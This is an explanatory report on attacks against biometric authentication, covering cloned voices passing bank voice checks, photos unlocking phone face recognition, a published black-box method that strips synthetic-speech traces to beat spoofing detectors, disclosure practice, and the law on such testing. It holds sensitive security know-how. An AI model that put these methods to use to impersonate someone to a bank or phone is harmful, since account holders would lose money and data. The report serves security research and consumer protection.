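All of the services from the first three tests still offer voice checks. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on 9 November 2026, calls a voiceprint "secure, accurate and reliable" and repeats that the system can detect a recording. The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) confirms that the tax office still enrols callers' voices. HSBC tells customers on its *Telephone banking* page that fraudsters may steal a security number but "can't replicate your voice". The bank now also lets customers confirm a call in its mobile app, which doesn't depend on the voice.

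Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page assures customers that only they will be able to reach their account information by voice. It also advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because some synthesisers share a voice. The bank therefore knows that a synthetic voice can be a security risk, but it warns only synthesiser users.

The tests don't show whether the same clones would still work. Lloyds said it was adding defences, and a new detector could stop a 2023 clone without changing the public description of the service. Vahl's result gives some reason to doubt those defences, because Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, accepted her clone after Lloyds had promised countermeasures. Halifax still had voice identification in November 2025, when it told one customer that he was not eligible for it, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*.

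The banks' description has also influenced an official ruling. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, from early 2026, a customer of first direct, an HSBC brand, complained after failing its voice check. The ombudsman found it fair for the bank to rely on Voice ID, partly because it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". A reporter's brother had imitated an HSBC customer nine years earlier, but the decision may well be right on other grounds, since the call quality was poor and the bank had offered another way to verify him.

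### Kassis and Hengartner's attack on voice authentication

A reporter's single success doesn't show how often the method works. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, measured success rates in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. A joint laboratory of the university and Huawei funded their earlier preprint, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021).

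In a 2021 preprint, Kassis and Hengartner attacked systems that combine a speaker verifier with a detector of spoofed speech. They identified features that detectors use to recognize synthetic speech and wrote a program to remove them. The attack did not require access to the systems' internal workings. The preprint covers both smartphone apps and telephone calls, where the line removes part of the sound.

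The attack succeeded 99% of the time within six tries against some of the weaker systems. A single four-second attempt against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre product, succeeded 10% of the time, and repeated attempts over less than 30 seconds raised the rate to more than 40%.

If attempts were independent, a 99% chance of success within six would mean about a 54% chance on each attempt, and a limit of three would still let in 90% of attackers. For Amazon Connect, where each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 27% of the time. Limiting attempts therefore protects a system much better if it already stops most fakes. Real attempts are probably not independent, because some victims' voices are easier to fake than others, in which case repeated attempts add less.

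The 99% figure comes from the systems that were easiest to fool and doesn't describe the average bank. But it shows that adding a spoofing detector to a speaker verifier doesn't necessarily prevent spoofing. Amazon announced in 2025 that it would end support for its voice check in May 2026, though that decision may have been unrelated to the attack.

### Photo tests of phones

Consumer groups test phones in their own laboratories, so they do not need to enter anyone's account or ask an operator for access. They enrol a face, hold up a photo of it and see whether the phone unlocks.

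WeLiveSecurity (2019) describes an early round of phone tests by the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond and criticises how little the association said about its method. In Britain, Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* gives figures for a first batch of phones that the group began testing in August 2022. Both groups have since published much larger totals. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* gives those for Which?, and TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) gives those for Consumentenbond.

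| Tests | Models tested | Models a photo unlocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, reported in January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, from August 2022, first results | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, from October 2022, published in 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026, models still on sale | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The rise may reflect which models the groups chose to test rather than makers weakening their phones, since a year with more budget phones will produce more failures. Speight's yearly figures for Which? also go up and down, with 53% of models failing in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. But the two groups reached similar totals independently, and the choice of models seems unlikely to hide much progress since 2019.

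Price is a poor guide to which phones pass the Dutch test, since those that failed include Samsung's S25 Ultra, at €1,250, and an Oppo model at €1,300. Most Android phones use an ordinary camera, which does not measure depth directly. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape, so it can detect that a sheet of paper is flat. But Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10, which use an ordinary camera with better software, also passed, as did Samsung's S26 series.

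These are percentages of models, and the share of owners at risk could be quite different. If ten failing models sold 100,000 units each and one secure model sold ten million, 91% of models would fail but only 9% of owners would have a failing model. Neither Speight nor TechCentral.ie says how many photos or attempts the testers allowed per phone. That matters little for the phones that failed, because they unlocked, but a phone that passed might have unlocked with a better photo or more attempts.

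Several manufacturers told Which? that face unlock was a convenience and that customers who wanted more security should use a PIN or fingerprint. Fairphone pointed out that Android blocks weak face recognition from approving payments, and most British banking apps don't accept it either. A thief with the phone and a photo of its owner could still read messages and email, and reset other passwords through the email account. Which? therefore does not recommend phones that fail its test without clearly warning users during setup. Sandra Molenaar, director of the Dutch association, goes further and wants manufacturers to offer good face recognition or none.

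In July 2026 the Dutch association considered face unlock safe on all phones from Apple and Google. By November Apple was testing a different kind of face unlock for the iPhone Duo, a folding phone without the Face ID sensors. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) said a photo can't trick it. Three days later, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026) reported on a blogger's video in which a single photo apparently unlocked the phone. Informal tests like these can easily disagree if the photos, lighting or phones differ. The feature was also still in trial software, which Apple may change before release.

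Olma (2026), in *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID*, quotes Apple's statement to Gizmodo that the face unlock feature on its folding phone lacks the protections of Face ID but is about as accurate as Touch ID, its fingerprint reader, which has a false match probability of 1 in 50,000. That figure is the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone, and it doesn't measure how often a photo of the owner would work. Apple has limited what a successful attacker could do. The feature opens only the outer screen of the folded phone, can't approve payments or fill in passwords, and stops working after 45 minutes without an unlock until the owner uses a fingerprint or passcode.

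### From one success to the risk of fraud

HSBC's statement that fraudsters can't replicate a voice is too strong, because Vahl's and Cox's voice clones both passed similar checks. Refuting a claim that something can't happen takes only one success, not a large sample.

A single success says very little about how often the attack would work. Joe Simmons stopped after his eighth try, so his result is one success following seven failures. Treating the tries as independent, 95% confidence limits on his chance per call are:

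- lower limit: 1 − 0.975^(1/8) = 0.3%
- upper limit: 1 − 0.025^(1/7) = 41%

Those limits apply to one twin imitating one brother. Selective publication can also mislead readers about how often such attacks work. If a clone passed a bank's check only 5% of the time and 20 reporters each tried once, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got in. A reporter who got in would have a story, but readers would probably never hear about the failed attempts.

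The reporters also had advantages that a criminal lacks. They knew their own personal details, could record their own voices cleanly, and in Vahl's case held the registered phone. A thief has to obtain the details, a usable recording and the phone, then pass whatever checks the bank makes before a payment. If each of these four steps independently had a 50% chance of success, about 6% of attempts would succeed.

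Banks cite their fraud figures in reply. HSBC (2021) credited Voice ID with stopping almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year and reported that the rate of attempts had halved. A voice check that a clone can fool may still reduce fraud if it replaces security questions whose answers criminals can buy or guess. However, HSBC's figures are its own, count fraud that it stopped, and predate the cheap voice cloning that Cox used.

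The statement "We have not seen any fraud" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a cloned voice that passes the check looks to the bank like a genuine caller. The attacker may not take money during that call. Vahl describes a woman who trusted a criminal posing as her bank because he knew her recent transactions. If he had learned them by calling the bank with a clone of her voice, the bank might well have recorded the loss as an ordinary telephone scam.

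To estimate the danger, a bank would have to make many attempts with the voices of many consenting customers, using only material that a stranger could obtain, and report every failure. It would then have to test whatever might replace the voice check in the same way and compare the results. Rachel Tobac, a security specialist, told Motherboard that organisations should move to multi-factor authentication, which combines different kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered device. Her advice is sound whatever the success rate of voice attacks, because a copied voice alone would no longer be enough.

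### Publishing an attack

People who publish attacks argue that operators otherwise have little reason to admit a weakness. HSBC introduced its three-try limit after the BBC gained access. Customers need to know about a weakness to decide whether to use an optional service, and other researchers need the method to check the result and test repairs. Secrecy can also deprive buyers of information, as it did when NIST withheld most of its attack types and DHS withheld its vendors' names.

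The argument against publishing a full description is that it helps people who could not have invented the attack. The harm can last for years, because a biometric system may be slow to fix and a victim can't change a face or voice as easily as a password. New attacks also draw on published ones. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025), which describes a later black-box attack on voice authentication, cites Kassis and Hengartner's paper.

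How much a publication adds to the danger depends on what offenders already know. Anyone can think of holding a photo up to a phone, so Which? tells offenders almost nothing new by naming the phones that fail, and owners learn to turn the feature off. Publishing a program that removes the traces of synthesis from a cloned voice is more dangerous, because few criminals could write one. The risk from Motherboard's article is somewhere between these. Readers needed to know that a cloned voice had worked, how many attempts had failed first, and what other information was used. The article also named the cloning service and described the change that finally worked, which made it more useful to imitators without making the evidence much stronger.

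*Coordinated disclosure* is the usual compromise in computer security. The finder privately reports the flaw to whoever can repair it, with enough detail to reproduce the attack. The two sides then agree on a publication date, and the finder normally publishes even if the repair is late, so that a vendor can't keep the flaw secret by leaving it unrepaired. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, ordinarily allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, allows 90 days and generally holds back technical details for another 30 if the vendor repairs the flaw in time. Reporters ask a bank for comment shortly before publication, which gives it a chance to reply but rarely enough time to repair the flaw.

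These deadlines suit flaws that a software update can fix, including some biometric weaknesses. HSBC said that it could adjust Voice ID's security settings, and limiting attempts is one of the simplest changes. A better spoofing detector takes longer because the supplier has to train it and check that it doesn't reject honest callers. If a phone needs a depth sensor, the fix may have to wait for the next model, and existing owners won't get it. Ninety days of silence would leave those owners using a weak lock without knowing it. It makes more sense to warn them early and withhold the details of any attack that is hard to work out.

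Testers may also not know whom to tell about a weakness. Centrelink and the tax office both used a voice system from Microsoft-owned Nuance, so a report to one agency would not have protected the other's customers unless the supplier passed it on. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact several organisations at once. If a weakness is common to most speaker verifiers, there may be no complete list of those affected, and telling more people makes a leak more likely.

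### Releasing the data but not the tools

The ASVspoof 5 organisers released their recordings but not the tools for making the attacks. Anyone can therefore train a detector on the fakes and check a published error rate. The fakes imitate audiobook readers, so an offender could not use them to impersonate other people to their banks.

The compromise limits research, because without the tools another laboratory can't make the same attack on new speakers or test it against a newer verifier. It also protects less than it appears to. Several of the speech programs are available to download and the organisers' papers explain how the adversarial filters work, so a skilled engineer could rebuild much of what the organisers withheld. Withholding the tools mainly stops people who would only have run finished software, though there are probably many more of them than skilled engineers.

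Security conferences have moved towards openness with exceptions. Since 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference in the field, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data or explain why they can't. The ASVspoof approach seems compatible with this rule, because a team with a working attack on voice authentication could cite the risk to bank customers as its reason for withholding the program, but the team would have to justify that decision.

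The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy deals more directly with flaws in systems already in use. Under its recent calls for papers, giving affected vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication is consistent with authors' ethical duties, and longer delays are acceptable only in exceptional cases. Authors must explain in the paper how they have handled or plan to handle the flaw, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. ASVspoof had no single vendor to notify because its contributors practised on stand-in systems instead of a bank's. Reporters and consumer groups do test named products, but conference rules don't bind them, and their editors decide how much warning an operator gets.

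## What the law says about four kinds of test

Conference rules and editors determine what testers publish, but the test itself can break the law. Whether it does usually depends on who owns the computer and whether the owner agreed to the attack, so the same cloned voice can be harmless in one test and part of a crime in another.

| Test | Whose computer | Did its owner agree? | Main legal risk |
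|---|---|---|---|
| A model run on the researcher's own computer | The researcher's | Yes | Software licences and copyright |
| A laboratory hired by the vendor | The vendor's | Yes, within the contract | Going beyond the contract, or making fake identity documents |
| A person testing their own bank account | The bank's | No | Breach of contract, and possibly computer crime |
| A researcher attacking a remote service with another person's cloned voice | The service's | No | Computer crime and identity theft |

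Statutes and supreme court rulings bind lower courts. A prosecutors' policy is only a promise about whom the government will charge, and a scholar's analysis is a prediction of how courts will rule, so a tester can't rely on either as a defence.

### Authorisation in US law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. It applies to almost any computer connected to the internet and has no exception for research. A separate provision covers sending a program or command in order to damage a computer. Victims can also sue, though usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

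The Act does not define authorisation, but it defines exceeding it as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about what this definition meant. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reports that four of them took a broad view, under which an improper purpose, such as breaking a service's terms of use, could be enough. Three took a narrow view and required the person to get around a technical barrier.

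Siva Kumar, who works at Microsoft, and three academic colleagues worked out what each view would mean for attacks on AI models. They imagined a paying customer of an online image-recognition service who knows nothing about the model's inner workings and has accepted terms based on Google's. The table gives their opinion on four of the eight attacks they considered.

| Attack | Illegal access, narrow view | Illegal access, broad view | Illegal damage |
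|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an altered input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Copying the model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupting the model's training data | No | Possible | Yes |

They call the attack in the first row "evasion", a word they also use for impersonation. Copying also matters for face recognition, because an attacker can compute a pattern on a copied model and then try it on the original. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who copied models from Microsoft, Google and other companies for less than $3.

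Siva Kumar and colleagues answer "no" in the first row because, they reason, the attacker bypasses no authentication gate and only tricks the service into an incorrect answer. That is reassuring for some tests of face recognition, such as Sharif and colleagues' 2016 queries to a commercial service, where a wrong name gave them access to nothing. It is much less useful for tests of a bank's voice check, because there the model is the authentication gate and an incorrect answer gives the attacker access to the account.

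The Supreme Court settled the disagreement between the appeals courts in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by using permitted parts with a bad motive.

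The ruling was narrow, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted, and it removes much of the risk in their broad-view column. But the court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and expressly left open whether a contract can close the gate or only technology can. A company that forbids attacks in its terms of use but has no technical barrier therefore has a weaker case than before, though not a hopeless one.

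Where the CFAA doesn't apply, the company may still be able to sue for breach of contract. SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning’s square peg*, which covers a conference talk by the same four people, calls contract law a better option for companies than hacking law, because well-written terms could forbid any kind of attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues object to relying on terms for security, because criminals ignore them and honest researchers who read them may give up a useful test.

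### Software on the researcher's own computer

A researcher who attacks a model on their own computer has the owner's permission, so the CFAA is rarely a problem, but the model's licence can be. InsightFace, a project that distributes popular versions of the ArcFace model, offers its trained models only for non-commercial research. A university can use them to compute an adversarial pattern, but a company preparing a paid test would need a separate licence.

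Suppose instead that the researcher wants to study a phone's face recognition software, which the manufacturer has encrypted. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person makes no illegal copies. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions to this rule, and one covers good-faith security research on computer programs.

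To qualify for the exemption, the researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner of the computer that runs the program. The work must also be designed to avoid harming people. The exemption doesn't protect researchers from other laws, including the CFAA, or allow them to distribute tools for breaking the lock. The Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption in October 2024 for three years.

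In the same month, the Librarian refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI models. The petition sought permission to get around protective measures to study bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office accepted that such research was valuable but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle. Researchers mostly feared losing their accounts or breaking the terms of online services, and an exemption would not remove either risk.

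The refusal leaves the security exemption intact, so researchers can still unlock the software on their own phones to test whether it accepts masks. The exemption less clearly covers unlocking it to test whether it rejects dark-skinned users more often than other users. That is a test for bias, and its result could be hard to describe as a security flaw unless the errors also let attackers in.

SC Media also reports that copyright law could conceivably cover attacks that manipulate an algorithm. If so, holding a photo up to a locked phone might count as breaking a digital lock. This seems far-fetched, and the security exemption would probably cover someone who bought the phone to test it.

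Publishing a working attack can also be legally risky. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. A paper that explains how adversarial eyeglasses work is unlikely to break this law. A finished program for getting cloned voices past bank checks could come closer to breaking it, which is another argument for the ASVspoof organisers' decision to withhold their attack tools.

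### A laboratory with the vendor's permission

A vendor can authorise attacks on its own computers, so a laboratory's protection depends mainly on what the contract allows. The contract should name the systems, the methods and the dates. It can't grant rights the vendor doesn't have. If the product runs on a rented cloud server, the cloud company's terms also apply. If a bank uses the same product, the laboratory needs the bank's permission to attack the bank's live version.

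The vendor also can't authorise fake identity documents, which a laboratory may want for testing software that checks passports or driving licences. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce a false identification document "without lawful authority", even with no intent to deceive. A government agency that sponsors a test is much better placed than a private company to provide that authority.

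British law is a little more flexible. Under the Identity Documents Act 2010, it is an offence to possess a false passport or driving licence without a reasonable excuse, and the maximum sentence is much higher for someone who intends to use the document to establish an identity. Research might well be a reasonable excuse, but a court would decide, so a laboratory would be wise to agree its plans with the authorities first.

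Tests of morph detectors usually avoid this problem because a blended face in an image file is not an identity document. The risk begins when someone prints it on a realistic passport or sends it to a passport office. An American who repeated the Peng! Collective's experiment would have to sign an application stating that the photo is a genuine, current picture of the applicant. Knowingly making a false statement to obtain a passport is a federal crime, and Britain has had a similar offence since 1925. Neither law has an exception for artists or researchers, and the accomplice's consent to the blending makes no difference.

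### A customer's own bank account

A customer who plays a clone of their own voice to their bank sees only information they are entitled to see. After *Van Buren*, that is a strong argument that they have not exceeded their authorised access. A prosecutor could reply that the bank gives access only to customers who pass its checks honestly, and that the clone bypassed a check. The prosecutor's argument seems weaker, because the caller really is the customer, but *Van Buren* doesn't settle the point.

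The legal position changes if somebody else makes the call. When the BBC's Dan Simmons let his twin imitate him on a call to HSBC, the account holder consented but the bank did not. A US appeals court considered a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had allowed the company Power to use their accounts, and Facebook then sent Power a letter telling it to stop. The court held that the users' permission was not enough after that letter.

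The judges explained the decision with an example. A bank customer may lend a friend the key to a safe deposit box, but if the friend arrives with a shotgun and the bank bans them from the building, the key doesn't entitle them to come back. A tester in the United States should therefore stop if a bank tells them to by letter, even if the account holder wants the test to continue.

Most of the reporters' tests took place in Britain, where the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require damage or a bad motive, and the maximum sentence is two years. Consent must come from someone entitled to control that kind of access, which for a bank's computer is presumably the bank.

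A customer could answer that the bank had already agreed to let them see their own account, or that they honestly believed it had. Both answers are plausible, and a prosecutor might see little public interest in the case. But a reporter's twin or a hired expert would find it harder to argue that the bank had agreed to their access.

Fraud is less likely to be an issue. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to a machine, so deceiving a bank's automated voice system can be fraud. But the offence requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or other property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. Checking one's own balance or moving money between one's own accounts involves neither, but claiming a refund for the transfer afterwards would be fraud.

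The most likely consequence is that the bank closes the account for breach of its terms. British payment rules also require customers to take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe. If a customer uploads their voice to a cloning service and a criminal later obtains the clone, the bank could try to refuse compensation because of the test. It would have to show at least gross negligence by the customer, which might be difficult when anyone can record a voice from a radio interview.

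### Another person's cloned voice

If a researcher clones a stranger's voice and uses it to enter the stranger's bank account, this is close to the standard case of unauthorised access under both the CFAA and the British Act. The researcher has no right to see the information, and the voice check exists to keep other people out. An honest research purpose might reduce the sentence or lead a prosecutor not to bring charges, but neither statute makes it a defence. The CFAA also covers attempts, so even a call that the bank rejects could be a crime.

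Other US offences can apply to the same call. The federal identity theft statute forbids using another person's "means of identification" in connection with certain other crimes, and it defines that term to include a "voice print". A defence lawyer could argue that a cloned voice is not a voice print, but the definition also covers other unique physical representations of a person. Faking the victim's phone number is also an offence if the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

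Banks also have special protection under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which forbids obtaining another customer's information by making a false statement to a bank's employee or agent. Congress wrote it with human victims in mind, so it applies more clearly to a researcher who fools a member of staff than to one who fools only the automated check. A bank and its agents may use such deception to test the bank's own security, but this exception does not cover an outside researcher acting without the bank's agreement.

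The stranger's consent would remove most of the identity theft problem, but the researcher would still need permission from whoever runs the computer. One way to get it is to rent the same voice-check product, enrol volunteers and attack that private installation, which protects no real customer's money or data. The supplier's terms of use still apply, so a careful researcher would ask the supplier first.

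This design costs some realism because it leaves out a bank's other defences. To measure those lawfully, a researcher needs the bank's cooperation.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people engaged in good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, more secure.

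A customer who tests their own account and reports the result to the bank seems to fit this definition well. A researcher who enters a stranger's account without asking would find it hard to claim that the test was designed to avoid harm, because they would see the stranger's financial details. The same research would be much easier to defend if it used consenting volunteers. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet.

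The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and a later administration can withdraw it. It covers only federal charges under the CFAA, not charges under laws against fraud or false passports. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or prevent a bank from suing.

### Research protections in Britain and the EU

The British government has promised researchers a statutory defence, but Parliament had not enacted one by December 2026. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by The Record in May, describes the proposal based on sources briefed on it. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. They would also need British nationality and an accreditation held by about 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce.

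On those terms, the defence would help with none of the four tests. Researchers who attack their own computers already have consent, as do laboratories that vendors hire, and a call with a cloned voice is not a scan. The rule about stopping would also prevent testers from measuring an error rate. If a clone first succeeded on the fifth call and the tester had to stop, the 95% confidence limits on its chance of success per call would run from about 0.5% to 60%.

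The government worries that a broad defence could give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that countries with less restrictive laws, including Germany, France and the United States, have had no trouble prosecuting criminals. The groups have an obvious commercial interest, and The Record gives no figures for prosecutions. Still, the concern about criminals doesn't explain why the reported plan would exclude nearly all academics.

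The government restated its promise on 9 December 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026), which promises a defence "so cyber security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution". That sounds broader than scanning, though it mentions companies rather than individuals. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The reform is supposed to be part of a National Security Bill, which was still "forthcoming" a few days earlier, according to Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026).

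Until the law changes, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. The Record describes a researcher who worked with the police and had admitted entering a criminal's network. A senior officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers complain that they can't get insurance or instruct staff on the basis of such assurances.

A 2013 EU directive sets a minimum standard for member states. They must criminalise deliberately accessing a computer system without right by breaking a security measure, at least when the case is not minor. Access is not "without right" if the owner or national law permits it, so each country can decide how far to protect researchers. A 2022 directive on network security encourages countries to protect them, but doesn't itself grant that protection.

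The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* names France, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal among the countries that have updated their laws. The group campaigns for reform in Britain, and its list makes these countries look more alike than they are:

- Belgium has a statutory protection for people who look for security flaws without the owner's consent. They must act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, send a first report within 24 hours and get official agreement before publishing.
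- Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It excludes several methods, among them phishing and social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access.
- The Netherlands relies on a prosecutors' policy. Prosecutors ask whether the researcher served an important public interest, acted proportionately and had a less intrusive option.
- France allows its cybersecurity agency to keep a good-faith report from prosecutors. This makes prosecution less likely but doesn't make the hacking legal.

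Even the Belgian law would not clearly protect someone who attacks a bank with other people's voices. One successful call may be enough to prove the flaw exists, so making hundreds more to measure the success rate could be more than necessary. In Portugal, the exclusion of social engineering would probably cover a cloned voice that deceives a member of staff, but it is less clear whether it covers one that deceives only a machine.

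### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The laws discussed so far restrict testers, while the EU's AI Act puts a duty on the companies that make certain systems. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake, including adversarial examples, which the Act mentions by name.

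Read literally, that wording covers a silicone mask or a cloned voice as well as a computed pattern, because all three are inputs designed to cause a mistake. But Article 15 sets no maximum error rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and delays in writing them were one reason the EU postponed the duty.

Article 15 was due to apply to biometric systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics.

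Annex III has three groups of biometric systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists two of them: remote biometric identification, such as a police camera that checks passers-by against a watchlist, and software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics. The third is emotion recognition. The Annex expressly excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

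That exclusion covers most of the systems that testers attack. Face unlock, a bank's voice check and a selfie comparison for opening an account all verify a claimed identity, so Article 15 does not normally apply to them. Annex III separately covers recognition systems used in border control but exempts those that verify travel documents, which probably excludes ordinary passport gates. Some of these systems have to meet other rules, such as the EU's requirements for electronic signatures and identity wallets, which refer to injection tests under CEN/TS 18099.

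Article 15 is therefore more relevant to adversarial eyeglasses than to cloned voices, since people would wear the glasses to escape a watchlist camera. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explains how the Commission would decide borderline cases. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission may treat several components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision. A liveness check sold with a watchlist system could then fall under Article 15, even though the same check in a banking app would not. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and EU courts could read the Act differently.

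A maker who breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives vendors of watchlist systems a good reason to hire a testing laboratory. Article 15 does not give outside researchers a right to test those systems, so anyone who attacks a live police camera server without permission is still subject to the national hacking law.

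## Consent and fairness for the people whose faces and voices are used

The owner of a recognition system can let a tester attack it, but can't consent on behalf of the people whose faces and voices the tester copies. Every test needs such people, both as genuine users whom the system should accept and as victims whom the false inputs imitate. Some of them sign a consent form, but others are never told about the test.

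| Source of data | What people agreed to | Can they withdraw? | What happens to fakes of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | Research, on terms set out in a form | They can stop taking part, but deletion depends on the form and the law | Depends on the form |
| Government photos | A visa application or border crossing, or nothing at all after an arrest | No obvious way to do so | Ordinary matching tests don't need any |
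| Volunteer audiobooks | Free public use of the recordings | Not in practice | Other researchers can download them |
| Synthetic people | Nothing, because they don't exist | Not applicable | No direct victim, unless the face or voice resembles a real person's |

### Paid volunteers

The 634 people in Howard and colleagues' study of dim light for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were paid. They consented under rules approved by an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for risks and proper consent. They could decline to have their skin tone measured, and some did. Those pictured in the published paper agreed to the use of their pictures.

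Nextgov's *DHS Launches Third Biometric Rally to Assess How the Tech Works* (2020) quotes Arun Vemury of DHS as saying that volunteers in an earlier series of tests understood their data would be used for research and would not go to "any sort of government system". But DHS records describe a system that holds a reduced version of volunteers' data and can share it with research partners. Vemury presumably meant that the data would not reach systems used for policing or border control, but a volunteer could easily take the promise more broadly.

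US rules for federally funded research let people stop taking part at any time without penalty, but they don't generally require researchers to delete what they have already collected. Once researchers have removed the names, they may be unable to find a particular person's pictures.

Agreeing to be recorded is different from agreeing to be imitated. *A Novel and Responsible Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ramoly, Komaty and colleagues, 2024) describes SOTERIA, a collection of recordings of 70 people who gave written consent. The researchers used the recordings to make more than 24,000 attacks, about 340 per person, with printed photos, screens and projectors. A widely used face recognition model accepted 89% of the attacks as the real person. Other researchers can obtain the collection, so a volunteer needs to know before signing that hundreds of convincing fakes of their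 face may circulate.

Many academic tests report much less about consent. None of the seven papers on wearable attacks in the 2020 review by Albert and colleagues discussed it.

### Google's face scans in Atlanta

A signed consent form doesn't prove that the person who signed it understood it. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that workers for Randstad, a recruitment firm hired by Google, had offered Black people $5 gift cards to play a "selfie game". *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) explains that players followed a dot on a phone while it recorded their faces to train recognition software. Many later said they had not known that the legal text they signed allowed this. Former workers described pressing people to sign without reading, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to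 target people of color*.

The workers approached students and homeless people, among others. One worker said they had been told to choose homeless people because they were "the least likely to say anything to the media". Kahn reports that some workers blamed Google managers for this instruction, but Android Central's *Google ends facial scanning program that was targeting homeless people* cites a worker who said no Google manager was present when it was given in Atlanta.

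Google suspended the project, called the details "very disturbing" and opened an investigation. It said the alleged conduct broke its rules on honesty and consent. Our Weekly (2019) reports that Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to the company asking what it would do to correct matters.

Google's stated aim was to make face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone work equally well for people with darker skin. That was a good reason to recruit Black participants, but it did not justify misleading them. An ethics committee would probably have objected to the "selfie game" and to choosing people because they were unlikely to complain.

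### Photos from arrests, visas and borders

NIST's 2019 study of racial differences in face matching used more than 18 million photos of over eight million people. NIST's Craig Watson says in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* that the photos came from FBI mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The photos pass legal, privacy and human-subjects reviews before NIST receives them. NIST runs developers' software on its own computers, so the developers never receive them.

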